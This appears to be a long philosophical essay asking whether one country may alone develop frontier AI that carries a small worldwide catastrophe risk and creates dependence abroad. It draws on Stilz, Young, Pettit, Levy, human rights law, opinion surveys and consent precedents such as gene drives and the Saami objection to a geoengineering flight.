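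Fu objected to ideological barriers, not safety limits, and he defended a right to use technology. A hospital in Kenya can use a tested AI system without Kenya building a frontier model. But the hospital would then depend on a foreign supplier, and dependence is one of Belmar's fears. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power, language models and AI industry. He also wants regions to be able to audit the systems they use.

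Having more builders could reduce dependence but increase the danger. If ten peoples each built a system with an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18%. Since peoples have equal rights, Arden cannot claim permission to take this risk and deny the other nine the same permission.

The catch-up argument also gives little support to the United States, which already has most of the world's AI computing power. It is more useful as a demand about how limits on AI should be written. Poorer countries could reasonably reject a rule that stopped them from building frontier AI while the leaders carried on, or one that gave them no share of the benefits.

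### What the United States and China said at the UN

Both leading developer states defended their freedom to choose in September 2026, though seldom in terms of self-determination. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to China Daily. His main reason was economic. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as refusing to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution".

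Trump came closer to an argument about self-rule when he complained of "globalist bureaucrats who nobody ever elected". He was talking about the UN in general, but the complaint would also apply to an international AI regulator. Belmar could make the same complaint about Arden, because Belmar's citizens do not elect Arden's government or the heads of Arden's AI companies.

In the same speech, he said American actions in Venezuela proved the United States would "no longer permit threats to America to gain a foothold" in the Western Hemisphere, The Straits Times reported. A government that acts against threats in other countries can't easily argue that other countries have no legitimate interest in threats within its own borders.

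The next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council against a drift toward "global governance". He also said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026) in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. At the same meeting, the Russian delegate argued more directly for national authority, saying that each state should decide on its own controls. The United States did not reject every agreement, however. The Center on International Cooperation notes that Washington and Beijing also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that week.

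IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that at a summit in Washington in June, Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty", which he described as "the ability to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs". Countries have this economic capacity to very different degrees, whereas the UN Charter gives peoples equal rights regardless of their ability to innovate.

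At the September meeting, Fu said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technologies, products and services, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He criticized exclusive blocs that force countries to take sides, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. The right to choose that he described mainly protects buyers of AI. China is also less hostile than the United States to international control. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework.

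On November 24, Fu told the Security Council that countries must "oppose using technological advantage to violate the sovereignty of other states", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). His argument is much closer to Belmar's than to Arden's. If China accepts the principle, it also has to apply it to Chinese AI systems that could harm other countries.

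### Where the right ends

Stilz holds that a people has no right to make decisions that "significantly harm others or threaten their essential rights". She wants such decisions regulated when their effects cross borders, and suggests international courts or oversight bodies, perhaps with proportionate representation for non-Western states. She thinks peoples may also have to form global institutions when basic justice depends on their cooperation, as it does with climate change and refugees. But she accepts forcing a self-determining people to submit to such institutions only to secure basic justice for others. Arden can therefore use her argument against a world vote on its ordinary policies, but not against all outside control of a dangerous project.

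The question is then whether the AI project exceeds this limit. Killing everyone in Belmar clearly would, but there is a 98% chance that this will not happen. Stilz's main example is pollution that actually reaches Bolivia, and Arden can say that a risk harms nobody if the disaster never happens. Belmar can reply that Stilz's limit also covers decisions that "threaten" essential rights, but it would still have to say how large a risk must be to count as a threat.

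Dependence is harder to classify. If companies in Belmar lose customers to better products from Arden, they are like the textbook salesmen, who had no right to those sales. If Belmar's government can no longer set welfare payments or collect taxes without Arden's cooperation, its people are closer to the Navajo after a larger majority has abolished their government. Ordinary contracts could turn the first situation into the second over ten years without anyone deciding to do so.

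Arden and Belmar will probably disagree about where the limit lies, and neither is a good judge of its own case. If Arden alone decided, the limit would restrain it only when it was willing, and if Belmar did, it would in effect have a veto. Stilz's courts and oversight bodies could avoid both problems, but they would need a standard for ranking the two claims and deciding who has to prove what.

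According to Xinhua, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said at the September meeting that a company should build a system only if it has strong evidence that people can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Arden would find it hard to meet that standard because its own assessors put the chance of a worldwide catastrophe at 2%.

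## The view that peoples who affect each other must share decisions

Stilz would involve courts and oversight bodies when a people's decision threatens the essential rights of others. In *Self-determination as non-domination*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2005) gave shared institutions a much larger role. She thought that peoples who affect each other are not fully self-determining until they have joint rules governing those effects.

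### From non-interference to non-domination

Peoples often want self-determination because they fear domination, and Young thinks the non-interference model, which gives each people sole authority within its borders, protects them poorly against it. She grants that such authority is a plausible ideal, since running your own affairs surely includes telling others to stay out of them.

One failure of the non-interference model is that it treats peoples as separate, although they trade, share rivers and often live in the same towns. A strong people can narrow a weaker one's choices without giving it any orders. In Young's example, the American government seldom tries to interfere in Mexico's internal politics, but it and American organizations restrict what Mexico's government can do, because the two societies depend on each other and the United States is much more powerful. Under the model,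 Mexico has no complaint, since nobody has overruled its government.

A rule that keeps foreigners out also fails insiders, because it stops foreigners from helping them when a government oppresses an ethnic minority or local customs let men dominate women.

In Young's non-domination model, the presumption is still that outsiders should leave a people alone. But a people has to respect the others it deals with, and outsiders who believe its actions harm them may claim a right to negotiate about them. Because the two sides may not agree, they also need a joint body, in which they have equal status, to work out how to settle such claims and to decide together about shared problems. If one people defies a joint decision and continues to dominate another, the presumption against interference no longer protects it.

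Weak peoples also have a claim to support under this model. Young took the idea from indigenous peoples, whom she treats as the normal case. Few of them want their own state. They want to control their land and run their schools and clinics within an existing state, and they often expect that state to help pay. Many of these groups could not govern themselves in practice without the money, though some of their neighbors call the expectation contradictory. Belmar would be in a similar position if it could not afford the experts it needed to question Arden's safety evidence.

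Young calls this arrangement federalism, which the political scientist Daniel Elazar defined as "self-rule plus shared rule". It does not require a strong central government, because the members can settle many matters directly with each other. Members can also have different powers, as Quebec and the other Canadian provinces do. Young applied the model to Israelis and Palestinians, imagining many small Jewish and Palestinian districts with joint institutions, though she offered this as an ideal, not a peace plan.

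### Power that nobody checks

Young adapted her idea of domination from Philip Pettit, who had developed it for individuals. Pettit belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which goes back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he traces the idea to *dominatio*, the Roman word for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will.

The standard example is a slave with a kind master. In the interview *What Is Republicanism?* (geopolitique.eu, 2024), Pettit explains that on the Roman view even a master who never interferes deprives the slave of freedom. The master might change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a cruel son, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. A free citizen can rely on the law and does not need anyone's kindness.

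Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, defines domination as a power of arbitrary interference. One agent dominates another in a choice if it can intentionally interfere with the options without the other's permission or control. Interference can mean removing an option, penalizing it or lying about it. An agent with this power dominates the other even if it has no wish to interfere.

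Suppose Belmar's tax and benefits offices run on systems supplied by a company in Arden. The company could raise its prices, change how the software assesses claims, or switch it off. Even if it never did any of these things, Belmar's ministers would have to consider how the company and Arden might react before criticizing either. So Belmar would have a complaint as soon as it depended on an unchecked supplier, even if the systems worked perfectly.

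On this account Arden wrongs Belmar even earlier, when it decides alone whether to put Belmar in that position. Belmar then has to hope that Arden is careful and honest, as Australia had to with OpenAI. The 2% risk of catastrophe fits Pettit's definition less well, because he defines domination by intentional interference and a catastrophe would be an accident. But Arden's decision to run the risk is intentional, and whether exposure to a risk can itself be domination is a separate dispute.

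### Free states and free peoples

Republicans have long held that a person can be free only in a free state, a view for which *Free states for free citizens!?* quotes the historian Quentin Skinner. Enroth, in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, quotes Skinner's definition of a free state as one that depends only on the will of its citizens. The political theorists Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni have applied this ideal to a globalized world, where other states, companies and international organizations can dominate a state.

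Pettit objects to outside domination because citizens lose control over the government that rules them. He sees nothing bad in the domination of a corporate body, such as a state, in itself. A benevolent colonial government might protect its subjects from each other very well, but they would depend on it to stay benevolent. Citizens of an independent state likewise do not fully control it if outsiders can block its policies.

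He then asks which choices a free people should be able to make without outside control, and calls them its sovereign liberties. They can include only choices that all peoples could make at the same time, much as one person's freedom does not include the freedom to assault others. They do not include contributing one-sidedly to global harms such as climate change or bacteria that resist antibiotics. International law must specify and protect these liberties.

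This supports the symmetry objection's extra premise that self-determination does not include permission to destroy another people's ability to exercise it. Building a system with a 2% risk of catastrophe is also hard to count as a sovereign liberty, since the total risk would grow if every people built one. But Pettit's word "one-sidedly" allows for projects that peoples carry out under common rules.

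He suggests a "straight-talk test" for whether a people is free in its dealings with others. Its representatives should be able to speak frankly, without having to beg or being entitled to give orders. Belmar would probably fail this test if its foreign minister kept quiet about Arden's laboratory while another minister renewed the contract for the benefits system.

Pettit's theory protects fewer peoples than Young's. He defines a people as the population that a state governs, so the Kurds would have no claim of their own. He would, however, count a tribal authority as a rudimentary state. According to *The domination of states*, he also thinks only representative states can claim non-domination from outsiders. *The domination of states* objects that dominating any state also dominates its people, who have the basic power to give themselves a constitution. Without a correction like this,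 a people living under a dictator would also lose its protection against foreign powers.

### Why independence was not enough

Long before Young wrote, leaders of newly independent countries had complained that other countries could dominate theirs without ruling them directly. *Worldmaking after Empire* (Getachew, 2019) studies English-speaking African, Caribbean and African American thinkers in the three decades after the Second World War. Historians often describe decolonization as the replacement of empires by nation-states. Getachew argues that these thinkers also wanted to rebuild the international order, because a new state would remain vulnerable in a world that powerful countries controlled. When Ghana became independent in 1957, its leader, Kwame Nkrumah, said its independence was "meaningless" unless the whole continent became free.

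The first of the three projects Getachew describes was to make self-determination a right at the United Nations. AAIHS's *The Impossibility of Black Sovereignty* describes Resolution 1514, the General Assembly's 1960 declaration against colonialism, as a legal barrier against domination.

Many countries remained economically dependent after legal independence, a condition that Nkrumah called neocolonialism. He and Eric Williams of Trinidad therefore proposed regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean, with larger markets, joint development plans and common security. Other leaders rejected such centralized federations, and the projects failed.

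In the 1970s, Michael Manley of Jamaica and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania promoted the New International Economic Order. Their countries exported raw materials, which were losing value relative to the goods they had to import. Manley and Nyerere compared poor countries to a working class that had produced the rich countries' wealth. They wanted more bargaining power for poor countries, redistribution and a more democratic way of running the world economy.

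Unlike Margalit and Raz, these leaders treated economic dependence as a threat to self-determination, so Belmar's worry about relying on Arden's systems seems less of a stretch of the concept. Their history gives less reason for hope about the remedy, since two of the three projects failed and rich countries rejected the most ambitious one.

### What Arden and Belmar would owe each other

Arden could not defend its project by pointing to its referendum, because under Young's model it does not have sole authority at home. Belmar could not stop the project just by refusing, either. If it could, Arden would depend on Belmar's unchecked will, and Belmar would dominate Arden instead. Both would have to bring their cases to a common procedure and accept the result, even if they disliked it.

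These duties would also bind Belmar. If the common rules required outside tests before anyone trained a very powerful system, Belmar could not host a company that wanted to avoid the tests. Arden would have to help pay for the experts Belmar needed to take part as an equal.

Common rules could end the domination without ending the dependence. They might require suppliers to give two years' notice before withdrawing a system, let Belmar keep a working copy, and send disputes to an arbitrator that neither country controlled. Belmar would still use Arden's software, but the rules would limit what Arden could do. The 2% risk is harder to address with common rules, because they would have to apply before Arden built the system.

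Stilz would impose such rules on an unwilling people only for the sake of basic justice, while Young thinks every people needs regulated relations with others to be fully self-determining. Her joint body would represent peoples rather than hold a single worldwide vote, so it avoids Stilz's doubts about a world electorate.

The model is less clear about what Arden may do before a joint body exists. Arden would at least have to negotiate directly with Belmar. It could hardly use the lack of common rules as an excuse if it had refused to discuss them.

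### Who decides who decides?

Jacob Levy (2008), in *Self-determination, Non-domination, and Federalism*, objects that non-domination isn't enough for Young's purposes. It helps people judge whether a decision is good, but a federation also needs to establish who has the authority to make it. Suppose Belmar complains to the joint body that Arden's project dominates it, and Arden replies that the project is an internal matter. If the body may intervene only against domination, it has to decide whether Belmar is right before it can know whether it may hear the case.

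Levy would settle jurisdiction in advance. Neer (2009), in *Institutional Political Responsibility in a Complex Environment*, explains that Levy separates the scope of a group's authority (the issues it covers) from its degree (how independently the group may decide them). An indigenous nation can have almost complete independence on a few issues. Others may try to persuade it, but it has the right to say no. Levy thinks that also having to negotiate over who holds this right "unavoidably tends to multiply initial power imbalances".

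Belmar would benefit from such clear boundaries in its own public administration, where a right to exclude Arden's systems protects it better than a right to hold talks about them. For the laboratory, however, a boundary drawn along the border would favor Arden.

But Levy also holds that rights of non-interference apply only within certain domains, which need not follow borders. Peoples could agree in advance that projects that risk worldwide catastrophe fall within no single people's domain. Pettit's list of sovereign liberties would work in much the same way. The joint body would then only have to check whether a project was of the listed kind, and could do so before anyone had decided whether the project dominated Belmar.

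Someone would still have to write the list and revise it, since a list from 1990 would almost certainly not have included frontier AI. A court might do this, but Neer argues, in response to a similar proposal by the political theorist David Held, that courts get their legitimacy from the institutions around them, so a court that rules on the limits of those institutions puts its own authority in doubt.

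Levy concedes that Young's optimism about democratic argument may support a more fluid system, in which people often debate which institution does what. Such a system is easier to accept for disputes about water or zoning than for a project that one side could finish during the debate. Levy's critique therefore gives Belmar a reason to want fixed rules, but it does not establish that Arden may decide alone.

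### Neighbors and strangers

Young's main examples are peoples who live side by side. Israelis and Palestinians share scarce water, roads and a labor market, and she bases her argument for federalism on such close interaction. Neighbors can also bargain across many issues, so a people that gives way on water can ask for something on roads. Arden and Belmar, by contrast, might be on different continents and share little except the danger.

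Young thought her model applied in principle "to the entire world", and that no region could fully realize it alone. For example, she thinks Israel dominates the Palestinians if one looks only at Israel and the occupied territories, but that Jews look vulnerable to an Arab majority in the wider Middle East. In *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000) she proposed separate global regimes for issues such as trade, human rights and the environment. As Neer describes them, each would have a "thin set of general rules" about how governments and others must take account of one another. Peoples who share only one danger could likewise share rules for that danger alone.

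This answer works better for catastrophe than for dependence. Arden has reason to fear a catastrophe caused by a system someone else builds, so it could gain from rules that also restrained its rivals. Under rules about dependence, it would give up some of its power over Belmar and gain little except Belmar's trust, which it may not need.

Young's global plan also raises doubt about whether Belmar would take part as a people. According to Herr's *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* (2008), Young wanted cities and regions to deal directly with global authorities, largely bypassing nation-states and nations. Herr objects that this makes nations irrelevant. If Belmar's three largest cities each had a seat in the joint body, the people of Belmar might have more representatives but none who spoke for them as a whole. A defender of shared rule can keep Young's argument and drop this part of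 her plan, since she elsewhere treats peoples as the holders of self-determination.

### Bargaining between unequals

A right to negotiate does little for a people that cannot realistically refuse a deal. Arden could offer Belmar cheap medical software in exchange for its support, and Belmar might accept because its hospitals had no alternative. The joint body would record an agreement between equals, although Arden had largely dictated the terms.

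Herr argues that weaker democratic nations need a right to non-interference before Young's federalism can work. Young keeps a presumption of non-interference, but Herr would make it a firmer right. She defends "polycentric nationalism", in which colonized or formerly colonized peoples seek independence and recognition as equals. Arden, by contrast, uses non-interference to protect a strong people's project.

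The New International Economic Order shows how much bargaining power matters. In the GJIA interview *Adom Getachew on Anticolonial Worldmaking of the Past and Present*, Getachew says that a debt crisis in the 1970s undermined the poor countries' position. Rich countries made some attempts to meet minimal demands, but that opportunity had passed by the time Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher were in office. She also says that theorists such as Samir Amin and Immanuel Wallerstein would have considered the project futile even if it had succeeded, because they believed that closer integration into the world economy deepens its hierarchies.

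Young's remedy is to support weak peoples until they can negotiate competently. The support would have to come mainly from richer peoples, who could use it as another means of pressure. Pettit recognizes this problem and wants several states to provide aid together, so that the recipient does not depend on a single benefactor. He also advises weak states to form coalitions instead of relying only on global bodies that stronger states may influence. Belmar and 20 similar countries could buy AI systems jointly, train evaluators together and refuse Arden's terms as a group. The coalition would not make them Arden's equals, but Arden would find it harder to win them over one at a time.

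### When the joint body dominates

A joint body could also come to dominate some of its members. Getachew argues that membership in the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, gave Ethiopia and Liberia heavy obligations and limited rights, and created the conditions for their domination instead of protecting their equality. An AI body might similarly require expensive inspections of small countries while the leading developers wrote the standards.

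Voting rules create other dangers. Voting by population would leave Belmar as weak as it would be in a joint referendum. If each people had one vote, a citizen of Belmar would count 15 times as much as a citizen of Arden, and many small peoples could outvote a few large ones. Requiring a majority of the peoples as well as of their combined population would reduce both problems in a large body, but in a body of two it would give each people a veto.

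Pettit wants international bodies to follow standards that all their members can recognize, because otherwise these bodies may dominate their members. He proposes a "tough-luck test" for decisions within a state, under which citizens who lose should be able to regard the result as bad luck, with no reason to blame a hostile or biased will. The test can be extended to peoples. Belmar could regard losing one dispute about software contracts as bad luck if it won others and the same rules applied to Arden, but not if the same large bloc outvoted it every time.

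The test is less reassuring about the 2% risk. A fair body might approve Arden's project over Belmar's objection. If the catastrophe then happened, Belmar would be destroyed even though no one had dominated it, and it would have no chance to win a later vote. The body could require a larger majority for irreversible risks. If three-quarters of 20 peoples had to approve such a project, any six could block it, but no single people could.

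## The view that persons hold the claim, and who speaks for a people

Belmar's objection, Arden's defense and Young's joint body all treat peoples as holding the claim. Many liberal philosophers think only persons hold such claims. On this individualist view, if Arden's system killed everyone in Belmar, Arden would wrong 4 million people, but Belmar itself would not be an additional victim.

### Why only persons might matter

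Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that defenders of sovereignty rely on a bad analogy between states and persons. Persons should run their own lives because they have aims and suffer when others thwart them, but a state has no aims or feelings apart from those of the people in it. Beitz valued self-determination as a means to just institutions, and he concluded that a state may demand that outsiders not interfere only if its institutions treat its people justly, or would come to do so without interference.

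Allen Buchanan doubted that citizens of a democracy govern themselves. In *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004), he ties a state's legitimacy to its protection of basic human rights and rejects the idea that a state is a club that citizens run purely for their own benefit. On this view, everyone has a duty to help ensure that all persons live under institutions that protect their rights, so Arden's government can't claim to answer only to Arden's voters.

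In *Climate Change, Human Rights, and Moral Thresholds* (2010), Simon Caney argues that human rights set a minimum for every individual, and that larger benefits to others do not justify pushing anyone below it. On this view, polluters cannot excuse deaths from heat or flooding by pointing to the wealth their industries created. Nor could Arden offset deaths in Belmar with profits at home.

Individualists can also say that counting peoples gives strange results. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion. If each counts as one people, the death of either population counts as one loss, although about 140,000 times as many people would die in India.

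Talk of peoples can also help bad governments. In 1976, South Africa's apartheid government declared independence for the Transkei, a territory it had set aside for Xhosa people, and presented this as self-determination. It then stripped many Xhosa of their South African citizenship, including some who had never lived there. If Belmar were a dictatorship, its ruler could object to Arden's project in the people's name and drop the objection in return for surveillance software.

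### The right to life

Human rights law may already give grounds to condemn Arden's project, without any theory of peoples. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the right to life obliges states to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They consider the right, which appears in the 1966 covenant on civil and political rights and in regional treaties, to be customary law as well, so it would bind even states that have signed none of these treaties.

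The right to life prohibits arbitrary killing. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, judges whether a killing is arbitrary by considering whether it is legal, whether it is proportionate to its aim and whether less harmful means were available. Druzin and colleagues think that no medical or military aim could make extinction proportionate. But the prohibition binds only states, and companies do most AI development. Under UN principles, companies should respect human rights, but the principles are not legally binding.

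Druzin and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a further duty, which requires states to protect people's lives from threats that others pose. They extend this duty to frontier AI in several steps:

- The threat need not come from a human being. The European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a natural disaster, so it could also cover a system that nobody controls.
- The people in danger may live abroad. In a 2017 opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that states can be responsible for serious harm to people outside their territory from activities within it.
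- The danger need not be certain or immediate. The Human Rights Committee's 2019 commentary on the right to life covers "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can breach its duty even if nobody dies.

A state with this duty must assess the danger, license and supervise the activity, and require its operators to take precautions. Arden could hardly call the danger unforeseeable, since its own assessors estimated it at 2%.

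The argument is weakest on uncertain risks. When the European Court considered whether the police should have protected a particular person, it required a "real and immediate risk" to that person's life. The committee explicitly endorsed precaution for environmental dangers, but extending it to AI is the paper's own proposal. The paper also cites *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the committee considered what rising seas might do to Torres Strait Islanders in 10 to 15 years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect or relocate the islanders.

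Enforcement would be difficult too. China has not ratified the covenant, and the United States has long maintained that it does not apply to people outside US territory. Neither country lets individuals bring complaints to the committee. Still, the right to life has a much longer record in court than any claim that self-determination protects a people from foreign technology.

### Arden's own dissenters

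Suppose 40% of Arden's people opposed the project. They would number 24 million, six times the population of Belmar, and the 2% risk would mean 480,000 expected deaths among them. Some would be children who could not vote. The symmetry objection does not cover these opponents, because it concerns what one people may do to another. Individualists think Arden wrongs these opponents as much as it wrongs Belmarians.

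Arden can reply that its dissenters took part in a fair vote. Democracies often impose risks that some citizens voted against, for example by raising speed limits or building nuclear power plants. Most people accept this because they share in the benefits, expect to win some other votes and can go to court if the government neglects safety. Belmarians have none of these protections against Arden's government.

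That difference gives Belmarians an additional complaint, about how Arden decided. It matters much less to the complaint about the danger itself, since a vote does not make anyone's death less bad. Arden's dissenters also cannot move away from the danger, as people who lose a vote on a nuclear plant can, because the catastrophe would reach every country.

### What a people can lose when nobody dies

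The individualist view has more trouble with losses that leave everyone alive and no poorer. In 1933 the legislature of Newfoundland, then a dominion close to bankruptcy, agreed to suspend self-government. A British-appointed commission ran the country from 1934 to 1949 and opened small hospitals along the coast. Many Newfoundlanders were probably better off than they would have been under their bankrupt government, but they elected nobody to govern them for 15 years.

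An individualist can explain Newfoundland's loss of self-government by saying that each adult lost a vote. But seats in the British parliament would have restored those votes, and Newfoundland would still not have governed itself. Ireland was in that position before 1922, when it had seats in the British parliament but did not govern itself.

Money does not always make up for a collective loss. In 1980 the US Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which the United States had taken in 1877. The Sioux tribes refused the money because they wanted the land back. With interest, the fund has grown to more than $1 billion, and many tribal members are poor and would gain from a payout. Their refusal is hard to understand if the tribes are only trying to make each member better off, though an individualist could say that the members care about the land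 more than the money.

Joseph Raz offered a position between the two views in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), in which the right belongs to the group but its value comes entirely from what it does for persons. A group has a right when its members' interests in a shared good together justify imposing a duty on others, although no single member's interest would be enough. One Belmarian's wish to live under Belmar's own institutions can't oblige 60 million people in Arden to change their plans, but the same wish shared by 4 million people might.

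The covenant on civil and political rights similarly gives members of minorities a right to enjoy their culture with other members of their group. In the Torres Strait case, the committee found that Australia had violated this right but not the right to life.

Beitz and Caney could probably accept much of Raz's account, so the dispute over whether persons or peoples hold the claim is smaller than it seemed. Each Belmarian can object to the 2% risk as a threat to their own life, without appealing to collective rights. Belmarians need those rights mainly to object to dependence, which kills nobody and may benefit many people but is a loss they suffer together.

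### Governments and referendums

If Belmar has a claim of its own, someone has to make it, and international law usually accepts the government in that role. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind their state without showing special authorization, even if unelected. Arden would then know whom to consult, but Belmar's foreign minister might be speaking only for a small ruling family.

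It is reasonable to hold someone who consents for a people to a higher standard than someone who objects. An unelected ruler usually wants to stay alive, so an objection to a deadly risk may well serve the people too. The same ruler's consent is less reliable, because Arden may have paid for it. The difference is smaller when the issue is dependence, since a ruler may reject foreign software to keep control of censorship.

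Individualists would add that even an elected government can't sign away its citizens' lives. If Belmar's parliament approved Arden's project, it might waive the complaint Belmarians have as a people, but each Belmarian could still object.

A referendum involves more of the people, but it can reduce a complicated choice to a yes or a no, and its wording can sway voters. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 how large this effect can be. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one group, 72% chose the safer program when it was described as saving 200 lives, but only 22% of another group chose it when it was described as letting 400 people die. Belmar's voters might likewise react differently to "a 2% chance of catastrophe" than to "a 98% chance of safety."

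### What surveys can and can't establish

Opinion surveys can reach people their governments ignore. But pollsters have mostly asked how people feel about AI in general, and the results vary with the question.

Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (The News International, 2026) reports that, across countries, a median of 37% were more worried than excited about AI and a median of 41% were equally worried and excited.

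By contrast, a Gallup survey found that optimism about AI outweighed concern across 37 countries, although Western countries were very worried (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). In 34 of the countries, more adults had positive than negative feelings about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*).

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of people in 32 countries, reports that almost equal shares were excited and nervous about AI, and many were both. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited on average, and those in Europe and North America were more nervous. In earlier editions, Ipsos noted that its samples in several poorer countries were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population, so these surveys may miss many of the people with the least influence over AI.

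Part of the disagreement may come from which answers the surveys offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compares five American surveys and finds that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In one of Pew's surveys, 37% chose the middle answer and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Even so, negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

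Pew Research Center came closer to Belmar's question in 2025, when it asked people how much they trusted several countries and the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Its report *How People Around the World View AI* is based on 28,333 adults in 24 countries and separate samples in the United States. A median of 37% had a lot of trust or some in the United States, and 48% had little or none, according to *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025). For China, the figures were 27% and 60%. In 2026, across seven middle-income countries, medians of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union, The News International reported.

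None of these answers amounts to consent. Someone in Kenya might trust American regulators more than Chinese ones and still want neither country to build a system that could kill everyone. Public First, another polling company, found that loss of human control was among people's most common fears about AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. But these fears don't amount to refusal either, since people may accept a danger they fear if the benefits are large enough.

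Even a perfectly worded survey about Arden's project would not authorize anyone to negotiate, and people who answer a pollster have not agreed to be bound by the result. Surveys are more useful as a check on those who claim to speak for a people. If Belmar's government consented to the project while 80% of Belmarians opposed it, Arden would have good reason to doubt the consent. Trust in governments also varies widely. Pew Research Center found that 89% of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece.

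### Peoples without a state

Peoples without a state often can't rely on a government to speak for them, and the state they live in may want a project they oppose. Indigenous peoples have therefore demanded free, prior and informed consent. Consent is free if nobody pressures or bribes them, prior if they decide before the authorities approve a project or anyone starts work, and informed if they know the project's purpose, size and dangers, and whether it is reversible. They decide through representatives they have chosen, and they can refuse.

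Under the UN's 2007 declaration on indigenous peoples, a state may not relocate them or store hazardous materials on their land without this consent. For mines and other projects affecting their land, the state must consult them in good faith to obtain their consent. Lawyers disagree about whether indigenous peoples can then veto the project or only insist on serious negotiations. The declaration is not a treaty, and it mostly concerns what a state owes to indigenous peoples inside its own borders, so Belmar could not claim its protection, though it could use the same reasoning.

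Informed consent would be especially hard to get for frontier AI. Most countries lack experts who can evaluate a frontier model, and even the developers don't know how likely a catastrophe is. Arden could still explain the uncertainty, share its evidence and let Belmar choose its own advisers.

Governments have already applied the idea to gene drives, a technology that can cross borders. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to almost all of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists hope to use gene drives against malaria-carrying mosquitoes, but one could be very hard to recall after release. In November 2018, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country but not the United States, agreed on conditions for any release, even an experimental one. One condition is that, where appropriate, developers should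 seek or obtain the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

The governments kept wide discretion. "Seek or obtain" allows a release after a community has refused, and the decision also defers to national circumstances and laws. But it recognizes that people may have a claim because an organism could reach them, even if the laboratory is elsewhere.

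A local community's consent isn't always enough for a project to continue. In August 2025, Burkina Faso's military government ordered the research project Target Malaria to stop, shortly after the project released, near a village, genetically modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. The project said the local community had agreed. The villagers had heard about the plan directly. The government was responsible for a much larger population, but it had come to power in a coup.

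In February 2021, the Saami Council and three Swedish environmental groups objected to a geoengineering project at Harvard. The Saami are an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia and Russia, and the council is a federation of Saami organizations in four countries. The Harvard researchers were studying whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. They planned to launch a balloon from Kiruna in northern Sweden that June to test equipment, without releasing any particles. In a letter to the project's advisory committee, the council and the environmental groups wrote that the technology could have catastrophic consequences and that nobody had consulted the Saami before arranging the flight.

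The Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight in March, and the advisory committee recommended consulting people in Sweden first. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The environmental groups had also objected, so nobody can say whether the Saami would have succeeded alone. The Saami also don't always take a single position, since those in Sweden elect a parliament separate from the council.

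The flight itself endangered hardly anyone, so the Saami Council was mainly objecting to what the research might lead to. Belmar's objection to a training run in Arden might be similar if the run itself were safe but brought a dangerous system closer. The Saami had an advantage, however, because the researchers wanted to launch from traditional Saami territory, whereas Arden's engineers don't need anything from Belmar.

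### When one answer binds everyone

Peoples can make different choices about dependence. Belmar can refuse Arden's software while its neighbor buys it. They can't choose separately whether to face the risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because it falls on all of them. If Belmar's refusal is binding, it stops the project for peoples who want it, and if another people's acceptance is enough, Belmar faces the danger anyway.

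A dispute is much easier to settle when the dissenters can be exempted, as Denmark's vote on the Maastricht Treaty shows. The treaty needed the approval of all 12 members of the European Community, and in 1992 the Danes rejected it by fewer than 50,000 votes. The other members then let Denmark stay out of the common currency and some other policies, and the Danes approved the treaty in 1993. Arden can't offer Belmar a similar exemption, because human extinction would include Belmar's people.

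Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of parties grows, which was already a problem with giving every state a veto. Each of the UN's 193 members would need to be about 99.6% likely to agree for there to be an even chance that all of them would, assuming they decided independently. In practice many governments follow their allies, which makes unanimity more likely.

Including peoples without a state makes unanimity harder still. The UN often cites a figure of 5,000 indigenous peoples. Even if each independently had a 99.99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be only about 61%. A rule that leaves these peoples out is easier to satisfy, but it lets states consent to a deadly risk on behalf of peoples who may not trust them.

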